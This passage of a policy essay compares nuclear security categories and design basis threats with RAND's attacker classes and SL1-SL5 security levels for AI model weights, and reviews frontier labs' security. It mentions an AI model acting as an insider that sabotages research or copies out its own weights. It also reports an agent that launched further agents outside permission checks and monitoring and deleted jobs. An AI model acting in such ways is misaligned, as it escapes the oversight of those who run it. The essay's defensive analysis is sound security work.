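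As an exception, fresh fuel inside the protected area of a power reactor would come under the reactor security rules. The NRC considers these rules more stringent, but they are designed to protect against sabotage. The same proposal would loosen them, for example by dropping the minimum of ten armed responders per site. The NRC expects the whole package to save industry and the agency between $561 million and $1.01 billion over thirty years, depending on the discount rate.

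Lyman's employer, the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), opposes most of the package, but UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) describes the stronger protection for HALEU as a "bright spot". Comments closed on 27 July, and the rule was probably still a proposal in late October. gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (2026) reports that the NRC at that time finalized its first major change to reactor regulations under the executive order behind both measures. That change concerned the evidence companies can use in licence applications.

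### What sharp lines buy and what they cost

The table is easy to apply, despite its faults. An operator can work out the category from the material's weight and isotopic composition, and an inspector who repeats the measurements should get the same answer. Neither has to estimate how skilled a thief might be. The operator also knows what protection a store will need before building it. Consistency between sites matters too, and in 1997 the IAEA warned against letting one facility appear more vulnerable than a similar one nearby.

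The table also helps governments make supply agreements. Two states that disagree about the terrorist threat, or will not share their intelligence about it, can still agree that a shipment contains 6 kg of plutonium and write the matching level of protection into the agreement. If each government instead had to weigh every relevant factor, the protection might fit individual cases better, but the exporting state would find it much harder to tell whether the importing state had complied.

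AI developers have no measure equivalent to the mass of nuclear material. The easiest number to use is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A table based on it would be easy to audit but much less closely tied to danger than one based on the mass of plutonium, because compute measures the effort of making a model and only indirectly what the model can do.

The most obvious drawback of sharp thresholds is that requirements jump at each one. The jump between 4.9 and 5.0 kg is mild, because the requirements rise by only one category. The jump at 20 percent enrichment is larger, although no physical property of uranium changes that abruptly. Twenty-five kilograms of uranium at exactly 20 percent contain 5 kg of uranium-235 and are in Category I. At 19.75 percent, a holding with the same 5 kg of uranium-235 weighs only about 300 g more but is in Category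 III, two categories lower.

When requirements rise sharply at a threshold, people tend to stay just below it. According to Kemp and colleagues, most designers of reactors that need HALEU favour an enrichment of 19.75 percent, because more uranium-235 makes their work easier but fuel at 20 percent counts as highly enriched. AI companies would have a similar incentive to train models just below a compute threshold.

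Splitting a holding is another way to stay below a category threshold. The rules on adding lots together limit this within a site but do not cover material at different sites. A company with 9.8 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium could keep half of it in each of two cities and have two Category II stores. It could also send the material abroad in two separate shipments, neither of which would need the escorts that the annex requires for Category I. Splitting does improve security in one way, because a thief who robs one store gets only half the material. But each store has weaker protection, so a group able to rob both would find it easier to steal the full amount than if it were kept in a single Category I store. Whether splitting helps therefore depends on how likely a double theft is. US regulators once dismissed that possibility for research reactors.

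Regulators can make the jump in requirements between categories less abrupt by adjusting requirements to the site, as the NRC proposes for Category II. They could then require better protection for a large store of HALEU metal and allow cheaper protection for a small stock of coated pebbles. But operators could also use this flexibility to bargain requirements down. The table would lose some of the clarity that made it useful, because an outsider who knew only the category would no longer know what protection the site had.

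Sharp lines are also slow to change once many states have accepted them. In a footnote to the foreword of its 1989 edition, the IAEA recorded that a number of member states wanted the category table reviewed "as soon as possible". More than three decades later, the quantities are the same. Changing them in the convention would require another slow treaty amendment. The delay does little harm where a line is based on physics. But the treatment of HALEU was based partly on the assumption that nobody in the industry would keep much of it in one place, and that is becoming less true while the line stays the same. Most lines for AI models would depend on similar assumptions about what a model can do and who has the hardware to run it, and they could be out of date within a year or two.

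## Stating which attacker must be stopped

A nuclear operator needs to know which attackers to prepare for, as well as the category of the site's material. Governments describe these attackers in a design basis threat. The NRC has had one in its regulations since 1979, and the IAEA added the idea to its recommendations two decades later.

### Threat assessment, design basis and worst case

The threat assessment comes first and establishes which groups might attack, what they want and what they can do. A worst case is the most damaging attack anyone can imagine, however unlikely, such as a battalion of soldiers with air support. The design basis threat is a decision about how much of this the operator must be ready for. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for the US Congress, explains that the NRC's version represents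 the attack plants must be prepared for if the public is to have adequate protection, rather than the largest possible attack.

Operators need such a limit because they cannot place vehicle barriers without assuming a bomb size, or draw up guard rosters without assuming a number of attackers. But a site can follow every rule and fully meet its design basis threat, and still fall to a bigger attack.

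### From intelligence to a requirement

The IAEA sets out its current method in *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021), which covers computer attacks as well as physical ones. The state first collects information from its intelligence services and police. Ek (2016), in *Pilot Approach to Develop a DBT-like Threat Statement from Open Source Data*, noted that a threat statement requires their input, but tested an approach that relies instead on public data about terrorist and criminal events. Even the NRC gathers no intelligence of its own and depends on what other agencies pass on.

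Analysts then list the possible adversaries, both outsiders and insiders, with their intentions and capabilities. There have been few attacks on nuclear sites, so analysts also have to judge whether each capability is relevant to the sites in question. The NRC's staff screen capabilities by first discarding those that a foreign army would be more likely to use than a terrorist group. For the rest, they consider who has used the weapon or tactic, how often, and how easy the weapon is to buy. They also ask whether it appeared in a stable country or in a civil war, and whether the target was as well guarded as a nuclear plant. By that last test, Chechen rebels' 2002 seizure of a Moscow theatre counts for less than an assault on a defended site would.

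The next step is to decide which of these adversaries the operator must be able to stop. The authority gives operators a description of those adversaries, and operators work out how such attackers might approach their site and design its protection accordingly. The IAEA also accepts an alternative in which the authority translates the threat into detailed rules for the operator to follow. That is easier for a small operator, but the authority must then foresee the weak points of every site.

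The state remains responsible for any threat that the authority leaves out of the design basis threat. In the United States, the NRC works with the Federal Aviation Administration on the danger of air attack, and the Department of Homeland Security has reviewed security outside the plants' fences. The authority must also regularly review the threat assessment and the design basis threat. NRC staff report to the agency's commissioners on the threat twice a year.

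### The attacker in the US rule

The public part of the US description of the attacker is in *Purpose and scope*, the opening section of the NRC's physical protection rules in the Code of Federal Regulations. It describes one threat of sabotage and another of theft. In both, the attackers are well trained, possibly by an army, and "willing to kill or be killed". They may attack as one group through one entrance or as several groups through different entrances, and they know which equipment or rooms to reach. They carry automatic weapons with silencers, explosives and incapacitating agents, and they may use vehicles on land or water.

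They may also have help from a passive insider, who supplies information, or an active one, who might open a door, disable an alarm or join in the violence. The rule then lists four other threats: an insider who is a threat in his own right, a bomb in a land vehicle, a bomb in a boat and a cyber attack. It describes the first three in a few words each but only names the cyber attack, without specifying the hacker's skill, time or money.

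The rule contains no numbers, so it describes the two threats almost identically. The number of attackers and the weight of the bomb are in a more detailed version that the NRC does not make public. According to GAO, the requirements for sites with weapon-usable material are stricter than those for power plants. Thieves need greater capabilities because they also have to get away.

The theft threat applies only to Category I quantities, so a company with a large store of Category II HALEU has no official description of a thief to plan against, though it may have other duties.

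### What changed after September 2001

The NRC first expanded its design basis threat after two events in 1993, the vehicle bombing of the World Trade Center and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant. It made a much larger change after the attacks of September 2001. On 29 April 2003, it ordered power plants to prepare for more attackers, a longer list of weapons and a bigger vehicle bomb. The plants had until late October 2004 to carry out new security plans.

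Congress then required a formal rule in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which gave the NRC twelve factors to consider, including large coordinated teams, several accomplices on the staff and attacks from the air. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2005) proposed to turn the 2003 orders into general regulations. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), the changes included attackers in several teams, boats, a wider range of land vehicles and a vehicle bomb timed to coincide with an assault. The final rule also added cyber attacks.

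World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reported that the new rule did not cover air attack, although the hijackers of 2001 had used aircraft. The NRC's commissioners had taken the view in 2003 that private guards could not reasonably be expected to defend against every threat, and that airborne attacks were primarily the federal government's responsibility. This division of labour is fair, because power companies should not run their own air defences, but it protects the plant only if the government actually defends against air attack.

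The industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, put the cost of security improvements since September 2001 at more than $1.2 billion for all 65 sites, or about $18 million per site.

### The dispute over how the NRC chose

GAO found the NRC's process generally logical and well defined, but criticized the steps between the analysts' first draft and the final text. In January 2003, the NRC's staff sent a draft to the industry and other agencies for comment. The Nuclear Energy Institute objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, and the staff reduced it to the size the institute had proposed. The institute also objected to several weapons, including one that would have made the plants' existing ballistic shielding obsolete and another that would have initially cost $1 million to $7 million per site to defend against. The staff removed some of these weapons.

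NRC officials told GAO that further analysis of the intelligence had led to the changes, and that vehicle bombs as large as the one in the draft were rare. GAO did not disprove this explanation, but objected that the same people were assessing the terrorists and hearing the industry's complaints at the same time. This made it look as if the threat had shrunk to what companies were willing to pay for. The NRC had combined the two tasks to save time, and said it would separate them in future.

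The commissioners also removed two weapons that the staff had judged terrorists could plausibly use against a US plant. One had been found in weapons caches in the United States, and the other had appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The commissioners also reduced the weight of equipment each attacker was assumed to carry. GAO accepted that they were entitled to consider what a private guard force could reasonably face, but the commissioners had no stated criteria for this, and the document summarizing their decision contained no reason for dropping the weapons. NRC officials replied that detailed criteria would limit the commissioners' discretion, and that the commissioners had explained their individual votes in the voting record.

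GAO's argument was stronger. A regulator may leave a weapon out of the description because terrorists are unlikely to use it or because private guards could not cope with it. Only the second reason requires action, which has to come from the government. Unless the regulator makes clear which reason applies, the police and the army do not know which threats they are responsible for. The Department of Energy, which protects its own nuclear sites, had included a number of weapons that the NRC left out, so the intelligence could also be read as supporting their inclusion.

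A threat description also needs a stated degree of confidence that protection will work against that threat. The NRC's regulations have long required "high assurance" of protection against the design basis threat. The NRC's proposed rule of June 2026 would keep the same threat but change this phrase to "reasonable assurance", which the commissioners had declared functionally equivalent in 2016. It would also let reactor owners rely partly or, with the agency's approval, entirely on police or other armed responders from outside the site. Some separate stores of used fuel could follow lighter rules that don't use the design basis threat. According to the NRC, its chairman, Ho Nieh, defended the changes by saying that the rules had "reflected the threats and technologies of the past". UCS countered that the proposal would let owners dramatically weaken their defences. If UCS is right, a site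 could become easier to attack even if the threat description stayed the same.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND's study of model weights classifies attackers by operational capacity (OC), the size of the operation they can mount. The names in the table are examples of who might belong in each class, and the definitions take precedence over them.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
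|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with general security skills | Days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One person with general security skills | Weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from various professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
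| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 experts, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The budget for each OC level covers a single operation. From OC4 to OC5 it rises a hundredfold, while the number of people rises only tenfold. Even the OC5 budget understates the resources a state can use, because the state has already paid for many of them in earlier work. An OC5 attacker also has state infrastructure and access built up over decades. RAND warned that the cost of developing an attack from scratch is therefore a poor guide to what the next attack will cost such an institution.

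Each class has all the capabilities of the classes below it. RAND had to merge money, skill, number of people, infrastructure and prior access to the target into a single scale, so very different attackers can share a class. A disgruntled engineer with no team or budget, for example, is in OC3 alongside criminal syndicates and terrorists because he already has a key card and a password.

To judge which thefts were realistic, RAND listed 38 methods of attack, from guessing passwords to armed break-in and military takeover, and scored each from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was for each class of attacker. For a class as mixed as OC3, the score reflects the member best able to carry out the attack. Eight methods were rated probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. The scores are a rough average of expert opinion from interviews with 32 people and later workshops. The experts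 agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower classes, so the scores are least certain for these two, the most dangerous attackers.

### Who writes the description, and who may read it

Unlike a design basis threat, which a government sets and an operator must meet, RAND's five attacker classes come from a research organization and bind no one. RAND invites readers to pick the class that best fits the attacker they are worried about and to adjust it if necessary. The classes are thus closer to the list of adversaries in a threat assessment. They become something like a design basis threat only when someone, at present usually the developer, decides that a particular model must be safe from, say, OC4. Even the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, which takes an OC5 attacker as its starting point, leaves each organization to decide which models need this protection.

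RAND published its figures in full, whereas the NRC keeps its figures secret. Both choices make sense. Terrorists who knew that a plant had planned for six attackers could bring seven. But secrecy has also made it hard for the NRC to reassure people who doubt that the threat it plans for is realistic. RAND's classes don't describe any particular site, so publishing them gives away very little and lets outsiders argue with them. AI developers could combine the two approaches by publishing the class of attacker they prepare for and keeping the details of their defences secret.

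The NRC's procedure also makes someone responsible for reviewing the threat regularly. The commissioners do not change the threat at every review, and in 2003 they said they expected a period of stability so that plants could catch up. RAND's figures date from 2024, and Thiergart and colleagues were still using RAND's OC5 figures in March 2026.

Both schemes cover insiders, but in different ways. The NRC requires plants to consider an armed assault helped by an insider, such as a guard. The industry objected in particular to including an active, violent insider, and estimated that defending against one would cost up to $8 million per site for equipment, plus $5 million a year for staff. The commissioners kept the requirement but accepted that a reliability programme could make such an insider less likely. The programme includes background checks, psychological evaluation, drug and alcohol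 tests, and an annual review by a supervisor.

RAND's experts also regarded insiders as a major danger, but its scale names them at a single level, which they share with the syndicates. OC4 and OC5 also cover inside help because each level includes everything below it, though a reader who looks only at the names could miss this. Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of vetting for staff and two-person rules for the most sensitive work. They also mention that the AI model itself might act as an insider, which has no nuclear equivalent, by sabotaging research or trying to copy its own weights out of the building. Their first draft has no measures specific to this threat, although they expect many of the defences against states to help.

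### When the attacker is a foreign state

The two schemes differ most over foreign governments. US rules do not require a reactor's owner to protect it against attack by an "enemy of the United States", whether a government or another person. The provision dates from 1967, before there was any design basis threat, and the Congressional Research Service (2008) says it arose from fear that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida. For model weights, states are the main concern. RAND's top two classes of attacker are states, and the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues focuses on them.

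The words "or other person" raise the question of whether a terrorist group counts as an enemy. The NRC did not use the provision in 2003 to excuse plants from defending against al-Qaeda. In practice, the dispute was about weapons. The industry called some of the proposed weapons, and the larger vehicle bomb, characteristic of an enemy of the United States, and one commissioner voted against two weapons on the same ground. The commissioners asked their lawyers for a paper on where the line lay, but received an analysis rather than a paper to approve.

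The exclusion is workable for reactors because a hostile state would probably use different weapons from other attackers. The company can guard against intruders with fences and guards while the government guards against missiles with air defences. Their work overlaps little because neither defence is effective against the other threat.

Responsibility for protecting weights is harder to divide between company and government. A company could reasonably leave a military takeover to the army, but a foreign intelligence service may prefer to bribe an employee, use a stolen password or exploit unpatched software, as criminals also do. The company may not know for months which kind of attacker it faces. The defences against these methods are inside its own network and personnel department, where the government has no staff. An AI developer that copied the reactor exclusion would therefore be leaving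 these attacks to a government that cannot stop them.

Making the company responsible for stopping every attacker may not be better. An OC5 operation could spend almost as much on one theft as the whole US nuclear power industry spent on extra security in the years after 2001. A defender does not have to spend as much as its attacker, but it cannot buy some of what it needs. Thiergart and colleagues describe their vetting scheme as the closest that a private company can feasibly get to government security clearance, and they leave open whether it is strong enough. They suggest that developers may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. A developer also has to describe its attackers without the secret reports that the NRC's analysts use.

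Dividing the duty by task would probably work better than dividing it by attacker. The developer would be responsible for its network, buildings and staff, whoever the attacker is. The government would provide intelligence about particular plots, checks on applicants against official records, and a response to armed force, none of which a company can provide itself. GAO's complaint about the NRC applies here too, since the developer and the government would need to write down who is responsible for each task and why.

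One difficulty would remain because the nuclear system relies on each state to guard the material on its territory, and a state might try to steal model weights from its own companies. RAND mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state stealing in secret, but it warns that a company will have a significantly harder time protecting its weights if its own country's intelligence services have a history of domestic operations. Government help with security could then give the attacker access.

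### What AI help does to the classes

RAND measures attackers by the people, time and money they need, and AI systems can now do some of the work that used to take people. The most detailed recent evidence is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations the AI company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals. A politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state spy each kept up campaigns against many victims, work that would have taken many skilled operators a year earlier.

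This is clearest in the criminal cases. One French-speaking operator used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and access keys left in the code. Another suspected member of the same loose group took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organizations, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In a third case, the attackers used one stolen developer token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

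The state operation gained mostly in speed. Anthropic linked it to Russian intelligence and counted more than 20 organizations among its targets, many of them in Ukraine. Its agents checked whether security products had detected its malicious software and, if so, altered and rebuilt the software until it was no longer detected. Detection normally delays intruders because they have to make new tools, and this procedure removes much of that delay.

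RAND's definitions already allow for such changes, because they refer to operations "comparable to" those of a given number of people. If one person with AI agents can do what ten experienced professionals would do in several months, that person moves up to OC3, even if they would once have been labelled an "amateur".

How far they move is less certain. The cases are good evidence that a single criminal can now do work on the scale of OC3, but much weaker evidence for OC4. The criminals were opportunists who searched the internet for whatever was open, whereas a thief who wants one company's weights has to get past that company's defences. AI agents also do not provide a state's other advantages, such as legal cover, tapped communication lines or an employee placed in the target company years ago. Anthropic selected its most notable cases, so they do not show how often similar attempts fail.

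In another respect, the cases may understate the change, because all of the hacking involved Anthropic's less capable models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, which have additional safeguards. Attackers will not always be limited to weaker models, and Anthropic notes that anyone can already download software that organizes AI agents for an attack.

A developer protected only against OC3 has reason to worry even if nobody new reaches OC4. RAND's scores refer to a single operation, and RAND cautions that many attempts together are more likely to succeed than one. If each OC3 operation had a 5 percent chance of stealing the weights, one attempt would probably fail, but 20 groups trying independently would have about a 64 percent chance of at least one success. AI help could raise both the number of groups and each group's chance of success.

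RAND expected the feasibility of some attacks to change substantially over time. Its feasibility scores are more than two years old and predate every case that Anthropic described. The NRC's staff look for new terrorist capabilities every six months, although rifles and truck bombs change slowly. Hacking with AI changes much faster, so a list of the attackers that model weights must be protected from needs review at least every six months, by someone with access to current intelligence.

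## The five security levels for model weights

RAND pairs each of its five attacker classes with a security level, from SL1, which stops an OC1 attacker, to SL5, which stops an OC5 attacker. To work out what a developer needs to buy, build and forbid at each level, RAND listed the ways someone could steal weights, estimated which attackers could use each method, and then chose measures against each method.

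### From attacks to measures

RAND's 38 methods of attack fall into nine broad types. Fifteen are ordinary computer break-ins, in which intruders run their own code on the company's machines, use someone else's credentials, defeat the system that controls access, or get around it, for example through a second copy of the weights with weaker protection. Five methods are specific to AI, among them distillation, or training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities. Three, including eavesdropping, give access to data or networks that are otherwise hard to reach. The other 15 rely on physical access, suppliers or people.

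RAND normally listed a method only if someone had used it in a real attack. It made exceptions for new methods that most of the experts who commented thought likely, and for a few advanced state methods that several experts vouched for without public evidence. RAND assumes there are other methods that security experts do not yet know about, so its list is a minimum.

To score each attack method consistently, RAND asked the experts to picture an average technology company with only the widely available defences of SL1, plus any defence that method was meant to overcome. An attack counted as a success if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if further steps remained. RAND disregarded opinions that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attacker could not do something its members had already done.

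If a method scores above 1 for a class of attacker, the measures against it belong in the benchmark for the matching level. For example, if a method scores 1 for amateurs and lone professionals but 3 for criminal syndicates, the measures against it first appear at SL3 and remain in SL4 and SL5.

This rule is cautious, because even a score of 2 is enough, but it only determines which attacks a level has to address. The experts scored attacks on a lightly defended company, so their scores do not measure how often an OC3 attacker would defeat a system with every SL3 measure in place. RAND relied on further rounds of expert comment to judge that. It also adjusted the lists to account for how measures interact and for the need for a second defence when the first fails.

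### Outcomes and benchmarks

RAND defines each level by the class of attacker a system can stop, then gives a benchmark, which lists the measures it estimates are the minimum needed to do so. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attacker, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. RAND attaches no percentage to either phrase. At SL4 and SL5, the definition covers only "most" operations in the class. This matters at SL4 because the leading states can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year and could try again after a failure.

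A company might implement every measure on the SL3 list and still miss a flaw that a syndicate finds. It might also reach the same level of security with different measures. RAND therefore says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and it expects to correct them over time.

RAND listed measures because general security frameworks have moved away from fixed levels and let each organization set its own requirements. Companies can therefore reach very different conclusions about what is adequate. RAND considers that reasonable when a company mainly risks its own money, but a problem when a failure could harm society. The drawback of a list is that staff may work through it instead of looking for weaknesses in their own systems.

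### From SL1 to SL5

Each benchmark includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | How the company stores the weights | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Internally, with encryption where practical | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Only on servers, with monitoring of copies | Not specified |
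| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled staff | In a central store on dedicated devices | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in most of their standard operations | In an isolated store with limits built into the hardware | 4 |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | On a completely isolated network, except for production use | 8 |

SL1 largely means using modern commercial products and cloud services properly. Staff log in with more than a password, have access only to what they need and update their software fairly often. RAND advises companies at this level against building their own security tools because doing so would probably introduce new flaws.

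SL2 applies basic security measures everywhere, because one overlooked device can let an intruder in. RAND cites the breach of LastPass, a password manager, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A patch for that flaw had existed for more than two years. SL2 also includes guarded data centres, outside security reviews and rewards for people who report flaws. It does not cover insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks at this level.

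At SL3, the developer has to assume that attackers already have an unexpected way in, such as an employee's access or a flaw unknown to the software's maker. RAND's main recommendation is to reduce what they can attack. Fewer people can use the weights, sensitive requests need approval from more than one person, and even authorized staff work through software that makes copying harder. The developer also searches its premises for hidden devices, sets up decoys to expose intruders, and secures its whole supply chain, including the air conditioning. Because OC3 includes employees as well as gangs, the benchmark combines the measures against both.

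SL4 assumes attackers whose methods may be years ahead of public knowledge. The developer can no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points, so it needs specialized hardware for every outside connection to the weights, and it may have to change how it builds data centres. RAND also asks for confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is working on it. The experts overwhelmingly supported it, but it was not ready for production in mid-2024. SL4 also includes measures that would be unusual in a technology company, such as vetting investors, occasionally testing employees' integrity and putting leak prevention ahead of other goals.

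At SL5, RAND asks for protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence. Software and hardware may come only from the company itself or an extremely reliable supplier. Everyone who enters the area is supervised, and engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair an urgent fault. RAND considered this level unattainable in 2024 and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it. RAND did not think anyone could use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, which made commercial services a particular problem.

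The number of layers doubles from SL3 to SL4 and again to SL5 because any single defence may have an unknown flaw. OpenSSL, a leading program for encrypting internet traffic, had 21 high-severity flaws reported in nine years, and many attackers find such flaws years before anyone reports them. If each layer independently stopped 80 percent of attempts, two layers would let through 4 in 100, four would let through 16 in 10,000, and eight fewer than 3 in a million. These figures are illustrative, and real layers are rarely so independent. A bribed administrator might be able to open several, and so might a supplier whose product is in more than one.

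RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over the details of SL3, and disagreed more deeply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. The SL4 and SL5 benchmarks are therefore informed proposals rather than established engineering.

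RAND generally advises companies to implement one level properly before spending on the next. But a company that has to move up several levels within a few years may need to start early on the measures that take longest.

### The draft standard for SL5

Thiergart and colleagues make this early start on SL5 in a draft from March 2026. It concentrates on requirements that companies must plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips, and leaves many other controls to later versions. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, whose technical side has about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier AI companies and government specialists. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft's acknowledgments list OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security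 chief among the contributors, though this does not mean that they endorse the whole draft.

The draft covers more threats than RAND's benchmarks do. Besides theft of the weights, it covers theft of research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, and attempts to alter or disable any of these assets.

The main measure is a network, cut off from all outside networks, on which the company trains its models and uses them internally. The network can link several sites, but each link needs two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. The weights are kept in "weight enclaves" within this network, each confined to a single facility. Only tested software with an approved digital signature can run in an enclave, and a limit on outgoing data makes it hard to remove the weights. AI models carry out any research experiments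 elsewhere on the network.

A company could not serve the public from such a network. The draft avoids RAND's problem of how to connect customers at SL5 because it is mainly meant for a company approaching fully automated AI research. Such a company's best models are worth more to it for internal use than as a product. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic already has an internal-only model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

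The buildings follow parts of the US government's rules for rooms that hold sensitive intelligence. They include shielding against signals that leak from equipment, and entrances designed to stop an intruder from following an employee in. However, the draft makes the company's own chief security officer or site security manager the accreditation authority, whereas a nuclear operator has to satisfy a national authority.

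The five grades of staff vetting range from baseline checks to verified interviews with the employee and with referees. Monitoring becomes more intensive at higher grades, and people with the most sensitive access may face restrictions after they leave. Only staff in the highest grade can enter the protected areas without an escort, and even they need a second person with them. Critical operations on the protected models require approval from two people.

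The supply-chain rules require a company to check hardware components for counterfeits and tampering, keep assessing its suppliers and extend its requirements to their subcontractors. The company must also isolate training data from outside until software and human reviewers have checked it for material designed to corrupt a model or sabotage research.

Chips may take the longest to fix. The draft calls for AI processors that protect a model even if attackers control the host computer or tamper with the processor itself. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend partly on the host's main processor for this protection, and chipmakers do not claim that their commercial chips resist physical attack. New hardware features take years to develop, so AI companies have to press for them while the supplier is still designing the chip.

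Besides their doubts about private vetting, Thiergart and colleagues consider reliable detection of corrupted data an unsolved research problem. They are also unsure whether long-distance links can be secured against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. For now, the draft requires companies to move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted physical media, which may make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

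The target date could also be too late for the draft's primary use case. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, and that Anthropic's chief executive has said AI may be only one or two years from autonomously building its next generation. If those forecasts are right, companies could need SL5 before they can reach it.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

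On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing security reviews and two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the US National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect their systems, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters could not independently verify the report. An earlier essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, gave a similar rating, calling the security of frontier AI companies broadly equivalent to SL3.

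Anthropic disputed how the report characterized the assessments, and said that RAND had conducted them without access to its internal systems. This is a serious limitation, because outsiders cannot see many SL3 measures, such as rules on who must approve access to the weights. A reviewer without access could miss good defences or credit a company for rules that its staff do not follow. The objection makes it uncertain whether Anthropic is at SL3 or slightly below, but does little to weaken the conclusion about states, which Anthropic had largely accepted in its own risk report in August.

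Anthropic published that report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A blog post about it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), summarizes the appendix on weight security. Anthropic's protections follow its own standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which combines security for the weights with safeguards against misuse. The security part is meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine previously unknown flaws into new attacks. Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, is currently secure against those insiders and states.

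ASL-3 and SL3 are different standards despite their similar names. RAND's SL3 covers disgruntled employees, while ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders. A company that counts some disgruntled employees as sophisticated could therefore meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

Anthropic left states out from the start, at first because it judged that its model would pose little extra danger in their hands. When it introduced ASL-3 with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described the security measures as protection against non-state threats. Under the standard, in a passage quoted by *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase the excluded attackers' ability to do harm. By August 2026, according to Faisal, Anthropic considered its security too weak for models at least as capable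 as Opus 4.

The August report lists ten controls, and some of them go beyond SL3. Hardware security keys are in RAND's SL2 benchmark, approval by two people and automated detection of unusual activity are in SL3, and a strict list of permitted programs appears only in SL4. But a company cannot reach a level just by adopting some measures from higher ones. RAND warns that extra spending against one type of attack does not make up for weak defenses against another, since a thief needs only one route to the weights. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls, so outsiders cannot tell how fully it applies them.

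The same report describes two lapses in access control and monitoring. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody accessed the weights. In the other case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents without the usual permission checks, and automated monitoring covered none of them. Anthropic found out only because one of them deleted many jobs. This appears to have been an accident, but the same gap in monitoring could also hide a deliberate theft.

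Zvi pointed out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. The public evidence therefore consists mainly of Anthropic's own account, which was not reviewed externally at the trust's request, and assessments by outsiders who had no inside access.

There is less public evidence about OpenAI. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into the company. At SL3, a second independent layer should still protect the weights after a break-in. But if three people can get past the first layer, a criminal syndicate probably can too.

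Anthropic expects weights to become harder to protect. It is adding computing power from providers whose security varies, and its models are improving faster than its defences. Stricter customer checks and defences against distillation can also give attackers more reason to steal the weights, because they make it harder to use or imitate a model without its safeguards.

Rosen's proposals resemble the upper half of RAND's security levels. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Rosen wants companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten supply-chain controls and restrict employees' access, even though this could slow model development. Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments with them. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser whom RAND thanked for contributing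 to its 2024 study, said the companies should "be required to do a lot more". *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports at least one step they have taken themselves, which is to hire from US intelligence. These recruits are useful because RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for a security team with experience of state attackers, but SL4 also requires new hardware and isolated storage.

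### Levels and nuclear categories

The two scales run in opposite directions. Category I calls for the strongest nuclear protection, while SL1 is the weakest security for weights.

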